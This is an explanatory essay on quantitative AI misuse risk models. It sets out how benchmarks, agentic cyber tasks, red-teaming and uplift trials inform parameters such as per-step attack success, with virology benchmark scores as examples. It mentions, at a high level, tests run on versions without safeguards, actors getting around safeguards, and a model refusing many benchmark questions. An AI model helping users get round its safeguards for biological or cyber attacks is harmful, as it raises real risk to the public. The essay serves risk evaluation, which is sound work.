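# Which parameters of an AI risk model each kind of capability evidence can inform

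## Risk models, their parameters and the main kinds of capability evidence

A risk model for AI misuse is an explicit chain from the people who might attempt an attack, through the steps they would have to complete, to the resulting harm, with a quantity for each link. Aviation and nuclear power developed quantitative risk models over decades, but the practice is new in AI. Most developers of the largest AI models have instead tied their safety policies to capability thresholds, adding safeguards when a model passes a certain level in tests of, say, biological or cyber skill. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object that this procedure never measures risk, so nobody can tell how much risk the safeguards remove or whether they suffice.

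A risk model can supply the missing quantity only if someone gives its parameters values, and test results are the obvious source for those values.

### The risk equation

Risk in this sense is the harm to expect in an average year. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a companion work from the same organisation, SaferAI, compute it as a product of three terms: how often someone sets the sequence of events in motion, the probability that the sequence runs to its end, and the size of the harm if it does. For misuse they split the first term in two, the number of actors and the number of attempts each actor makes per year (the attempt rate). AI could affect these separately, since a better prospect of reward may draw in new actors while automation lets each existing actor work faster. They also split the probability into the steps of the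 attack. Written out:

expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ × harm per successful attack

Each quantity on the right is a parameter of the model. The p's are the per-step success probabilities. Their product, the end-to-end success, is the probability that an attempt gets through every step.

To illustrate the arithmetic with invented numbers, suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt a certain kind of attack twice a year. The attack has three steps, with success rates of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4, and each successful attack does $2 million of harm. Now suppose an AI system raises the success rate of the middle step to 0.35 and nothing else changes.

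| | Without AI help | Middle step raised to 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year (100 groups × 2) | 200 | 200 |
| Attempts that pass step one (0.5) | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts that pass step two (0.25 or 0.35) | 25 | 35 |
| Attempts that pass step three (0.4) | 10 | 14 |
| Expected harm per year, at $2 million each | $20 million | $28 million |

The end-to-end success probability rises from 0.05 to 0.07, and the total rises by 40 percent, just as the middle step did, because the total is a product of the parameters. A rise to 140 groups, 2.8 attempts per group or $2.8 million per attack would also have produced $28 million, so one cannot tell from the total alone which parameter changed. The parameters differ in how far they can rise. A probability cannot exceed 1, so improving the middle step can at most quadruple the total, whereas the arithmetic sets no limit on the number of groups.

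The example simplifies in two ways. First, it gives each step a single probability, but many attacks offer alternative routes to the same point, and the chance of passing a step is then the chance that at least one route works. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats the first entry into a network this way, since an attacker may get in through a deceptive email or a software flaw. If these routes work independently with probabilities of 0.375 and 0.2, at least one works with probability 1 − (0.625 × 0.8) = 0.5, the figure for step one in the example. Second, it averages harm over time. Ten attacks a year at $2 million each and one attack per decade at $200 million both average $20 million a year, though few people would regard them as the same problem. Murray and colleagues recommend separate models for such rare extremes.

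### Baseline and uplift

The baseline is the value of a parameter when actors have no useful help from AI. Uplift is how much access to an AI system changes that value. In the example, the uplift is 0.10 in the middle step and $8 million a year in expected harm. Anterola and colleagues calculate AI-enabled harm by subtracting the baseline in this way, and point out that the difference can come from more attacks, a higher chance of success, more harm per success, or a mixture of these.

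"Uplift" also has a narrower use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives its most common meaning as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access. This definition leaves out any rise in the number of people who attempt a task, which counts for just as much in a risk model. Safety policies can be vaguer still. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one developer for setting a threshold of "material uplift" without a figure for what counts as material.

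The baseline to be subtracted is often hard to estimate. For their cyber models, Murray and colleagues define it as a world in which any AI that attackers have would fail even the easiest of the test tasks used in the models. They base its values largely on statistics from the preceding two to three years, before attackers had taken up AI widely. Those statistics are incomplete because attackers publish little, mostly about their successes, and victims may keep quiet to protect their reputation. Calculating a success rate also requires a count of failures. For an attack that nobody has yet attempted, the baseline number of actors is zero, so a statement such as "AI doubles the risk" has no meaning.

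The estimated increase in risk also depends on the comparison. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes marginal risk as the degree to which a given model increases risk beyond what is already within reach. Other AI models are already within reach. Suppose that systems on the market had raised the probability of the middle step in the example from 0.25 to 0.32, and a new system raises it to 0.35. Expected harm was $25.6 million before the new system, which adds $2.4 million. The uplift from the 0.25 baseline is $8 million. Both figures are correct, but readers learn little from either one unless the developer names the comparison.

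The $28 million also assumes that all 100 groups have access to the system and that its safeguards do not stop them. If only half have this access, 100 attempts a year succeed at the old rate of 0.05 and 100 at the new rate of 0.07, which gives 12 successes and $24 million. Murray and colleagues assume complete access in their cyber models because they judge that determined actors can currently get around most safeguards, and they suggest adding a factor for access once safeguards improve. A capability test by itself is evidence only about what the system can do for those who have access to it.

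### Why each step depends on the steps before it

The 0.25 for the middle step is the success rate among attempts that have already passed step one, not among all groups. Murray and colleagues and Anterola and colleagues both define their step probabilities in this conditional way, which is why the probabilities can be multiplied. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that every step succeeds equals the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. This doesn't require the steps to be independent, and they rarely are, because a group good enough to manage one step is likely to be better than average at the next.

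The difference is large enough to spoil an estimate. For example, 50 of the 100 groups might be skilled and always pass step one, while the other 50 always fail it. The skilled groups pass step two 25% of the time, and the unskilled groups would pass it 5% of the time if they reached it. Testing all 100 groups on step two in isolation would give an average success rate of 15%, and using that figure in the model would put the expected harm at $12 million instead of $20 million. The estimate would be too low, even though the test was accurate, because the test included groups that never reach step two.

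When AI helps attackers with one step, it can also change the conditional probability of success at the next. The increase to $28 million assumes that step three keeps its success rate of 0.4 when 35 attempts reach it instead of 25. But the ten additional attempts may well come from weaker groups that got past the middle step only with AI help. If only one in ten of those attempts succeeds at step three, they add 1 success instead of 4, and the total is $22 million. The measured success rate at step three then falls even though no group has become worse at it. Success rates can also affect the number of actors, because an attack that works more often will probably attract more attackers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models leave this link out.

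### The kinds of evidence

Developers and outside institutes test AI systems in four main ways. No human takes part in the first two, which Zhang groups together as automated assessments. It helps to separate these two because they require the system to do different things.

A knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of questions that a model answers alone, without anyone attempting an attack or handling equipment. The answers are graded against a key, and the model's score is sometimes compared with those of human experts on the same questions. One benchmark that Zhang describes has 322 questions, which virologists with doctoral-level training wrote to test practical laboratory know-how. Another, LAB-Bench, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on biological research, including the literature and the interpretation of figures.

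In an agentic task, the model uses tools over many steps, and its score depends on the outcome. Cybench is a set of 40 such tasks from hacking competitions, in which a solver has to find a hidden piece of text in a deliberately vulnerable system. Testers judge the result by the task's own criterion of success, though the time the fastest human team needed gives a rough measure of difficulty. Anterola and colleagues use a longer test, in which the model has to work through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. These tasks still test the AI system, with whatever tools and computing budget the testers allow it.

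In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model for dangerous assistance, or use it in an exercise, and judge how much it helps them. According to Zhang, they may look at how well it plans new experiments, tells good ideas from poor ones or serves as a laboratory assistant, and the results depend on who the specialists are and what resources they have. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red-team reports because they rarely include a comparison with what motivated people could have done using ordinary tools such as web search, and because the exercises stop as soon as harmful content appears, before anyone finds out whether a user could act on it.

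An uplift trial randomly assigns people to work on a task with or without AI, then compares the two groups' results. Zhang cites a study from March 2026 in which novices with access to several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only ordinary internet search. A study can be an uplift trial by design even if its organisers call it something else. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists a 2024 exercise that randomly assigned 15 red-team cells to use either web search alone or web search with a language model, and found no significant difference between the two groups.

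A fifth source, incident reports, records real events in which an AI system contributed to harm. In principle, these reports come closest to what a risk model describes, since they involve real actors, targets and damage. But Murray and colleagues did not use them to estimate uplift. In 2025 they judged reports involving AI too scarce for robust quantitative analysis, and noted that past incidents may be weak evidence of how newer models behave. They do rely heavily on ordinary incident reports, in which AI plays no part, to estimate the baseline.

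### From a test result to a parameter

The example assumed that the middle step rises to 0.35. In practice someone has to estimate that number, and the tests just described give other results: the share of questions answered correctly, the share of tasks completed, a specialist's verdict, or the difference between two groups of volunteers.

The 32-step network test shows how far a test result can be from the parameter a risk model needs, even when their units seem to match. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to a restricted group in April 2026, completed the whole chain in 6 of 10 trials, and they enter this as a success probability of about 0.60 on that test. A risk model needs the probability that a criminal group succeeds in attacking a live company. Every run of the test starts from the same fixed point of entry, so the result contains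 no information about how often an attacker would get in. Anterola and colleagues call it "not a direct estimate of operational cybercrime success" but regard it as the best public substitute.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) observes that safety benchmarks typically offer no direct mapping from scores to real-world harm. For cyber attacks, Murray and colleagues concede that no objectively verifiable data link a benchmark score to the uplift in any parameter. They would prefer controlled trials that compare attack success with and without AI, but such trials are expensive, cover only existing systems, and can't be run with some actors, such as a state's best intelligence hackers. They therefore ask specialists to estimate the parameter value that would correspond to a given score. Anterola and colleagues instead choose their own values and label them as illustrations.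 Both approaches rely on an argument, stated or unstated, to get from the test result to a value in the model.

Even a good trial can inform the risk model only with an assumption about how its result carries over to criminals. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) predicts that most laboratory studies of this kind will recruit college students. Suppose that students in an invented trial pass a task much like the middle step 20 percent of the time without AI and 30 percent with it. The criminal groups in the example succeed at the middle step 25 percent of the time without AI. If AI adds the same ten percentage points for them, the probability of the middle step becomes 0.35 and the expected harm $28 million. If AI multiplies their success rate by the same factor of 1.5, the probability becomes 0.375 and the expected harm $30 million. The trial doesn't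 show which of these rules, if either, holds for criminals.

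## Stating the parameter and the evidence in the same terms

The two rules gave different answers because students took the trial, whereas the risk model describes criminals. That difference is easy to see, but others are harder to notice in ordinary prose because a phrase such as "success at this step" can refer to different people, tasks and amounts of time. An analyst can find them by writing out the parameter and the test result in full under the same headings and comparing them line by line. Five headings cover most cases: who acts, which step they attempt, what access they have to the AI model, how much time they have, and what the result is compared with.

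### Filling in the heads

Describing the actor as "novices" or "a well-resourced group" is too vague. Zhang proposes specifying six attributes: skill with AI systems, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment and premises, money, and available time. Each attribute has graded levels, such as a "low" budget of $1,000 to $50,000. The attributes can vary independently, since a small cell may have little money but include a trained biologist and have a year to spare. In the safety policies of twelve developers, Zhang found some descriptions about this specific, including an attacker who has the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months to work, and $1 million of computing. Other policies used only labels such as "low-skilled", or named no actor.

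The entry for the step needs to state where the step begins and ends and what counts as success. The entry for access covers the version of the model, its safeguards, the tools attached to it and the user's training. One model can have several results, each for different access conditions. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says that firms often run cyber tests before they add safeguards, again afterwards, and once more close to release. Organisers of uplift trials also have to choose whether to test with safeguards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, notes that a trial of a model's maximum performance may require a version without safeguards, or help for participants in getting round them. The result then applies to people who can use the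 model without being limited by its safeguards.

Time limits matter more than they seem to, because testers often give a model repeated tries at a task and count it as solved if any try succeeds. Zhang asks whether 5 tries or 100 is closer to the number a given actor could make. If each independent try has a 3 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 5 succeeds is 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14 percent. With 100 tries it is 95 percent. An attacker who can practise on a private copy of the target may get 100 tries, while one working on a live network may get only one before the defenders notice.

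The last heading is the comparison. "Without AI" is too vague an entry, since it could mean no computer, ordinary web search or last year's models.

Wherever the two descriptions differ, the modeller should write down the assumption that would make the difference harmless or convert one number into the other. Measurement specialists have names for some of these differences, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a set from Salaudeen and colleagues. Construct validity is whether a test measures the property it is meant to measure, content validity is whether it covers all the relevant parts of that property, and external validity is whether the findings hold in other settings. Criterion validity is agreement with an already validated standard. Most parameters in a misuse model have no such standard, because nobody has observed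 how often AI-assisted attackers succeed at the corresponding step.

Anterola and colleagues carry out part of this comparison for the 32-step network test. They compare its type of attacker and method with those in nine attack scenarios from the SaferAI cyber models. Two ransomware scenarios come closest, but the attacker's aim in them is extortion, while the test ends in control of the network. Anterola and colleagues still use the ransomware probabilities for network takeover, and label them a placeholder. Because of that label, a reader who thinks extortion is much harder or much easier than takeover can tell which probabilities to change.

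Each assumption also has to fit the next. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) examines what justifies joining one claim about a benchmark to another. Suppose that test scores correlate with reasoning ability at 0.7, and that reasoning ability correlates with success at a real task at 0.7. The correlation between scores and success could then be anywhere from −0.02 to 1, so the claim that scores predict success needs separate evidence.

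### A worked claim

Here is an invented example of a common type of claim: "The model scores 80% on a troubleshooting test, so novices succeed more often at this step." In this example, the step is one stage of a laboratory procedure, and the test consists of multiple-choice questions about failed experiments.

| | Parameter | Test result | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Three novices who have completed the earlier steps | The model alone | Novices notice a fault, describe it accurately and recognise good advice |
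| Which step | The whole stage, ending in a usable product | Choosing the right explanation of a fault that the question describes | Faults like these are what defeat novices, who have the manual skill to correct them |
| What access | The public version, with safeguards | A version without safeguards | Novices obtain the same answers despite the safeguards |
| What time limit | Three months and $20,000, with repeated tries | One answer per question, with no materials to pay for | Novices can afford to repeat the work after each correction |
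| Compared with what | The same novices using web search and older models | An answer key | Novices would not have found the same answers anyway |

The 80 percent score weights every question equally, but some real faults are more common than others. If one common fault causes most failures and the model gets it wrong, the score overstates how much the model helps. The questions, or similar ones, may also have been in the model's training data. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this inflates benchmark scores, and a score that comes partly from recall is weaker evidence of how well the model would handle faults the questions don't cover.

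The estimated effect of the model depends heavily on what we assume about the novices. Suppose they complete the step in 20 percent of attempts with web search and older models. In half of the failed attempts, they notice the fault and describe it well. The model then gives the right advice 80 percent of the time, and the novices manage to carry it out half of the time. The model's advice turns 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 16 percent of all attempts from failures into successes, so the success rate rises from 20 to 36 percent. If the novices can carry out only one correction in ten, it rises to 23 percent. Under the first set of assumptions, even a perfect test score would raise it only to 40 percent.

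The test score is one of four factors here, and the claim contains no evidence about the other three. Even the 80 percent may be too high, because novices turn to the model after search has failed, when the remaining faults are probably harder. The calculation also assumes that safeguards never interfere and that wrong advice never ruins an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. "Novices succeed more often" is still a reasonable guess, since it requires only that the model rescues more attempts than it spoils. But a risk model needs the size of the increase, which depends at least as much on the novices' hands-on skill as on the AI's test score.

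### Which evidence bears on which parameter

The table below applies the same comparison to eight parameters and the four kinds of evidence. "Measures it" means the test directly measures the quantity for the people or systems tested, not for real attackers. "Bears on it if" comes before the main assumption needed to connect the result to the parameter. "No bearing" means the result contains no information about the parameter.

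| Parameter | Knowledge benchmark | Agentic task | Expert red-teaming | Uplift trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of capable actors | Bears on it if lack of knowledge is what stops people | Bears on it if the system can replace the skills people lack | Bears on it if specialists can judge what less skilled people could do | Bears on it if participants resemble a population of known size |
| Intent | No bearing: no human takes part | No bearing: testers set the goal | No bearing: specialists play a part | No bearing: volunteers do an assigned task |
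| Attempt rate | No bearing: no attempt takes place | Bears on it if labour limits the number of attacks | Bears on it if specialists can judge the labour saved and labour is the limit | Bears on it if attackers would spend saved time on more attacks |
| Per-step success | Bears on it if users can act on correct answers | Measures it, for the system acting alone | Bears on it if the specialists' verdict holds for the actor in question | Measures it, for the participants |
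| End-to-end success | Bears on it if knowledge is the main obstacle at every step | Measures it, for the system alone, if the task covers every step | Bears on it if specialists can judge steps that they do not carry out | Bears on it if other evidence covers the untested steps |
| Time and cost | No bearing: the score ignores both | Measures it, for running time and computing cost | Bears on it if specialists can estimate the savings | Measures it, if organisers record hours and spending |
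| Harm per attack | No bearing: an answer has no victim | Bears on it if success in the test means reaching costlier targets | Bears on it if specialists can judge the scale of damage | Bears on it if better work in the trial would mean more damage |
| Access despite safeguards | Bears on it if safeguards are on and attackers ask as plainly as the test does | Bears on it if safeguards are on and attackers use no further tricks | Measures it, for specialists who try to get past the safeguards | Bears on it if participants use the public version and try as hard as attackers would |

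The row for intent is empty because a capability test can't measure how many people want to carry out an attack. That number has to come from crime statistics, intelligence reports or judgement. If a model multiplies the number of capable people by an assumed share with intent, its estimate depends on that share as much as on any test result.

The table's label "bears on it if" covers both evidence close to the parameter and evidence far from it. Murray and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving up passwords or access. They used scores on Cybench and on BountyBench, a set of tasks built on real software flaws, and assumed that specialists could extrapolate from skill in hacking to skill in deceiving people. They list this among the limitations of their models. A hacking benchmark is much closer to a step in which the attacker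 exploits a software flaw, but both steps would get the same label.

Published models also differ in whether they let AI change the harm per attack. Anterola and colleagues hold it constant in their central calculations and let AI change only the number of attacks and the chance of success. Murray and colleagues ask specialists whether AI help would change the harm too, for instance by raising the ransom a group can demand. The second approach can capture an effect that the first excludes, but the specialists have almost no test evidence to constrain their answers.

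Only the uplift trial includes its own baseline. The other three kinds of test need a baseline from another source, and the differences listed in the worked claim apply to that baseline too.

### How finely to split a step

How well a test fits a parameter depends partly on how the modeller has divided the attack into steps. Several benchmarks match "finds a flaw in a web application", but none matches "gets into the network" well, so a modeller may want to keep dividing steps until each one resembles a test. According to Murray and colleagues, narrow steps are also easier for specialists to estimate, and they let modellers see which step holds attackers back.

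But dividing a step into smaller ones adds estimates that someone has to justify. Suppose the middle step of the running example, with its success rate of 0.25, becomes four smaller steps, each with a success rate of about 0.71. If each estimate is 10 percent too high, the product is 46 percent too high, because 1.1⁴ is 1.46. Independent errors would partly cancel, but errors that come from one shared assumption, such as "criminals do about as well as our volunteers", are all in the same direction.

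Dividing an estimate into smaller ones can also leave things out. A specialist who estimates the overall chance that a state's hackers get into a network draws on past break-ins by any route. Once the model lists particular routes, any route missing from the list counts as impossible. Murray and colleagues add that specialists may picture different methods when they make the smaller estimates, so that the product of those estimates describes no attack that any of them had in mind. Time is also a limit, since their procedure can take up to a month of part-time work from each specialist for a single risk model.

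They divide a step until a specialist can estimate each piece and the model includes each distinct way AI might help. They avoid pieces whose outcome would change the attacker's path, and pieces that an attack can succeed without. They leave a step whole when choosing how to divide it would introduce more error than it removes, typically because there are data on how often attackers succeed at the step but not on how they do it.

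For cyber attacks, Murray and colleagues start from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 aims, called tactics, and the methods that serve them, called techniques. They divide a tactic into techniques only if AI ability differs measurably between the techniques, and they include only techniques essential to the scenario. They don't divide a tactic if little is known about the actor's methods, as with state hackers, or if the tactic nearly always succeeds. This last rule makes sense because improving a step that already succeeds 85 percent of the time can raise the overall chance of success by at most about 18 percent.

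The pieces must then be combined correctly. In the earlier example, the two routes into a network had probabilities of 0.375 and 0.2. A group that can try both gets in half the time, but if trying one rules out the other, the group gets in 37.5 percent of the time at best. An attacker may also have to move from one machine to another many times. Murray and colleagues ask for a single probability that covers all of these moves, so a test in which the system makes one such move matches only part of that parameter.

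Double counting is the easiest mistake to make with narrow steps. Suppose the middle step's success rate of 0.25 comes from incident records, and so already reflects failures caused by detection. A modeller who adds a separate "avoids detection" step with a success rate of 0.6 counts those failures again and cuts the expected harm from $20 million to $12 million. To prevent this, Murray and colleagues sometimes leave out the step for evading defences, or set its success rate to 100 percent, when other steps already account for it.

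Modelers sometimes also give reconnaissance, the gathering of information about a target, a success probability of 1. This is correct if an attack cannot begin until reconnaissance has succeeded, because every attempt in the model has then already passed that step. Failed reconnaissance lowers the attempt rate instead. Suppose each of the 100 groups studies four targets a year and gives up on two of them for lack of information. The model should contain two attempts per group per year. Adding a reconnaissance step with a probability of 0.5 would count the same failures twice and wrongly halve the expected harm to $10 million.

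If AI help lets the groups complete reconnaissance on three of the four targets, the attempt rate rises from 2 to 3 and the expected harm from $20 million to $30 million, while every success probability stays the same. Better information may also make later steps more likely to succeed, and Murray and colleagues include that effect in the probabilities of those steps. An agentic test of reconnaissance can therefore inform both the attempt rate, which depends on how many targets a group can prepare, and the success probabilities of later steps, which may depend on the quality of the information found.

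## What knowledge benchmarks can inform

A knowledge benchmark measures none of the parameters directly. Its score is the share of well-posed questions that a model answers correctly by itself, and it can inform the parameters only with assumptions about the people who would use the answers. Those assumptions must be much stronger for a high score than for a low one, which needs only fairly modest assumptions.

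### The Virology Capabilities Test

The 322 virology questions mentioned earlier make up the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the best-known benchmark of this kind in biosecurity. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, built it to focus on why laboratory experiments fail, and some questions include images. The test covers methods that could serve both legitimate research and misuse, but leaves out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material. An analyst who uses the score in a misuse risk model must therefore assume that an AI model's knowledge of the topics covered is a fair guide to its knowledge of those left out.

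*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports an expert baseline of about 22 percent. The experts had not seen the questions before and had 15 to 30 minutes to answer each one, using any resource except language models and colleagues. In a working laboratory, an expert can ask a colleague or run another experiment, so this figure probably understates how well experts solve such problems in practice.

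OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored about 44 percent on the virology test. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the usual comparison, which is that o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on questions in their own specialties. The 94 percent is a share of experts, not of correct answers, and o3 got more than half of the questions wrong. Because the figure is a ranking, it also doesn't show how far ahead of those experts o3 was.

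The ranking is somewhat noisy because, as SecureBio points out, experts often answer only some of the questions. An expert who would score 44 percent on the whole test, the same as o3, would by chance get anywhere from 2 to 7 answers right on a set of ten questions about 95 percent of the time. On a different SecureBio test, the only expert to outscore OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had answered just two questions.

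Scores have kept rising. The table combines figures from SecureBio, Zhang and colleagues, and TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that compiles published results. The test settings differed somewhat, and the novices answered a sample of 60 questions, so small differences in score mean little.

| Who or what answered | VCT score |
|---|---|
| Novices with web search, up to 90 minutes per question | 5% |
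| Experts without AI | 22% |
| o1 (December 2024) | 35% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | 54% |

GPT-5.5 scored higher than every expert who took the VCT. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than every expert test-taker on all four of the organisation's knowledge benchmarks.

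These percentages look low partly because the scoring is strict. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it selects every correct one and nothing else. Even with four statements, a random selection is right only one time in 15. Someone who judges each statement correctly 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets a six-statement question right only 0.9⁶ = 53 percent of the time. At 78 percent per statement, that falls to 22.5 percent. A score more than twice that of the experts could therefore come from a much smaller difference in reliability on single facts.

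### LAB-Bench and its successor

LAB-Bench tests research skills that are more routine than those in the VCT, including searching databases and spotting the error in a laboratory protocol. Each question has one correct option, so guessing helps more than it does on the VCT. Zhang and colleagues found that models available in mid-2025 reached 60.5 percent on LAB-Bench when working alone. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have come close to the maximum score on some parts of LAB-Bench and have overtaken humans on others.

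The original test was easier because it offered multiple-choice answers and supplied the relevant figure or DNA sequence directly. Its successor has more than 1,900 tasks, mostly with open answers, and often requires the model to find the right paper or file first. Accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower on the successor, depending on the model and the type of task. Both tests cover much the same skills, so a model's score evidently depends on how the questions are asked as well as on what the model can do. Models may also have done better on the original questions partly because those are public and therefore more familiar.

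### What a low score rules out

In the earlier example, novices complete a laboratory step in 20 percent of attempts without the model. Suppose now that every failure comes from a fault that good advice could correct, and that the model can give the right correction for a share *s* of these faults. The model can then turn at most that share of the failed attempts into successes, so the uplift is at most (1 − 0.2) × *s*, even if the novices describe each fault perfectly and carry out each correction correctly.

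| Share of faults the model can correct | Smallest possible uplift | Largest possible uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 4 percentage points |
| 22% | 0 | 18 percentage points |
| 54% | 0 | 43 percentage points |
| 100% | 0 | 80 percentage points |

The upper limit on uplift rises with the model's knowledge, while the lower limit stays at zero, or below zero if bad advice ruins attempts that would have worked. A very low score on relevant questions is therefore a good reason to expect little uplift at this step. With a high score, the uplift could be near 43 points or near zero.

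A low score on a knowledge benchmark suggests a limit on how much a model can help with a step only if the step requires the knowledge tested. A model that knows little virology might still help someone organise a project or write convincing emails to a supplier. Even when the step does require that knowledge, the limit is not strict, because people using models can do better than the models alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, Zhang and colleagues found that novices using several models scored 27.8 percent, while the best model alone scored 21.1 percent.

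The score also has to reflect what the model knows, and some testing faults make it too low. Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the questions on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio modelled on the VCT, yet did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered. Reflection AI, which develops open-weight models (models anyone can download and run), counts refusals on this test as wrong answers in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A low score may therefore reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge, in which case a user who gets past the refusals will get better advice than the score suggests. Reflection AI also noticed that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, so the scoring software treated correct selections as missing. Errors in the answer key have a similar effect, because they cause correct answers to be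 marked wrong.

Test questions in the training data inflate a model's score. This makes a high score weaker evidence that the model knows the subject, but a low score is still informative, because a model that does badly even after seeing the questions is unlikely to know the subject. In practice, the danger is a false alarm. Leaked questions could lift a model's score above the experts' and lead its developer to wrongly conclude that it can no longer rely on the model's lack of knowledge.

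### Why low scores no longer reassure

METR says that until recently companies could cite models' below-expert scores on biology benchmarks to help rule out risk. Models now outscore experts on most of these benchmarks, so those scores no longer support that argument. This can happen without any flaw in the tests. The VCT has plenty of room above 54 percent, so it can still show which of two models knows more virology.

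A model that scores below experts could still help novices. The novices in the table scored 5 percent with web search alone, so a model that scored 15 percent would have had three times as many right answers while scoring well below the experts. Scoring below experts is better evidence that a model adds little for a trained virologist, but only if the model's knowledge doesn't fill gaps in the virologist's own.

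A harder test may require knowledge or skills that the attacker's step does not. World-Class Biology, another SecureBio benchmark, covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. A low score on it would be weak evidence that a model could not help a novice follow established methods, and GPT-5.6 Sol already scores 68 percent. Much of the extra difficulty in LABBench2 comes from finding the right document. Laurent and colleagues found that models read figures well when given the image and did worse when they had to locate the paper. A user who already has the paper can supply it, so failure on the harder version does not rule out useful help. Harder tests also become obsolete quickly. METR observes that models seem to beat most benchmarks within months, and estimates that the VCT cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million.

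The one remaining use of high scores is to compare a new model with those already available. Reflection AI tested its model Beam and twelve other open-weight models on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. All thirteen scored above 33 percent, which is higher than the median expert's score, and Beam came eighth with 48.5 percent. This result makes it less likely that Beam adds much molecular biology knowledge to what people could already get from other downloadable models, though it can't show that Beam is safe. A marginal-risk estimate depends on how much knowledge the new model adds.

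### Between a correct answer and a completed step

A person has to ask about the right thing to benefit from what a model knows. A VCT question includes the details a virologist considered relevant, sometimes with a picture, but a novice may not know which details matter. METR reports that 40 percent of participants in a randomized wet-lab trial never uploaded an image to the models, although images might have helped them find out what had gone wrong.

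Recognising a good answer is also hard. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with access to models were right about 45 percent of the time when they said they were 100 percent confident. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, models alone scored 49 percent and novices using models scored 25 percent, so the novices failed to submit many correct answers that the models could produce.

SecureBio describes the VCT as covering tacit knowledge, the know-how that practitioners seldom write down, so it is more relevant to hands-on skill than a textbook exam is. But a written question can test only the know-how that someone has put into words or a picture. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* therefore uses "real uplift" only for a gain in what an untrained person can competently do.

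Finally, the work requires equipment and materials, which no answer can provide. More than 50 specialists and officials discussed these obstacles at a meeting in June 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises their view that plausible technical output does not automatically lead to reliable biological results. It also warns against assuming that today's obstacles will last. Automated laboratories or better instructions could reduce some of them even if benchmark scores stay the same.

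### Three ways to misread a score

Entering a benchmark score as a success probability is a mistake, because test designers choose how difficult the test is, and their choice has no fixed relation to the difficulty of the attacker's step. If a modeller replaced the 0.25 for the middle step of the running example with GPT-5.6 Sol's 54 percent, expected harm would rise from $20 million to $43.2 million a year. The same reasoning would imply that practising virologists, who scored 22 percent, fail at 78 percent of the laboratory problems they meet.

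A modeller can't infer from "outperformed 94% of virologists" how much a model would increase the number of capable actors, because people may lack more than knowledge. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out a step but can't. If 50 of them lack only knowledge, and the others also lack skill, equipment or money, a model with perfect answers makes at most 50 people capable. If 500 lack only knowledge, the maximum is 500. The benchmark score is the same in both cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can widen the pool of people with access to biological expertise, but this refers to access to knowledge, and a modeller still needs evidence about what else those people lack.

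A score is also not enough to estimate how much time a model saves, because it includes neither the number of questions a project raises nor the time lost to a failed attempt. The experts had up to 30 minutes per question. If a project raises 20 questions and the model saves the full 30 minutes on each, it saves 10 hours, or about 2 percent of twelve 40-hour weeks. But if a single correct answer prevents a failure that would have taken two working weeks to repair, it saves 80 hours.

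### How much a score still tells us

A VCT score may still be informative as a sign of general ability. METR notes that scores on many benchmarks appear highly correlated across domains, so a model that does well in virology is probably also good at explaining, planning and interpreting vague questions, all of which could help a novice. The score therefore seems to provide some information about uplift, and it would be unreasonable to expect the same uplift from a model scoring 10 percent as from one scoring 54 percent.

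It is hard to tell how much a benchmark score should change an estimate of real uplift. If scores and uplift had a correlation of 0.7 across models, knowing the score would reduce the uncertainty about uplift (its standard deviation) by only 29 percent, since √(1 − 0.7²) = 0.71, and nobody has established that the correlation is that high. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the result of the wet-lab trial. METR says that the small effect surprised most of them. One trial isn't conclusive, but it suggests that people had been inferring too much from the scores.

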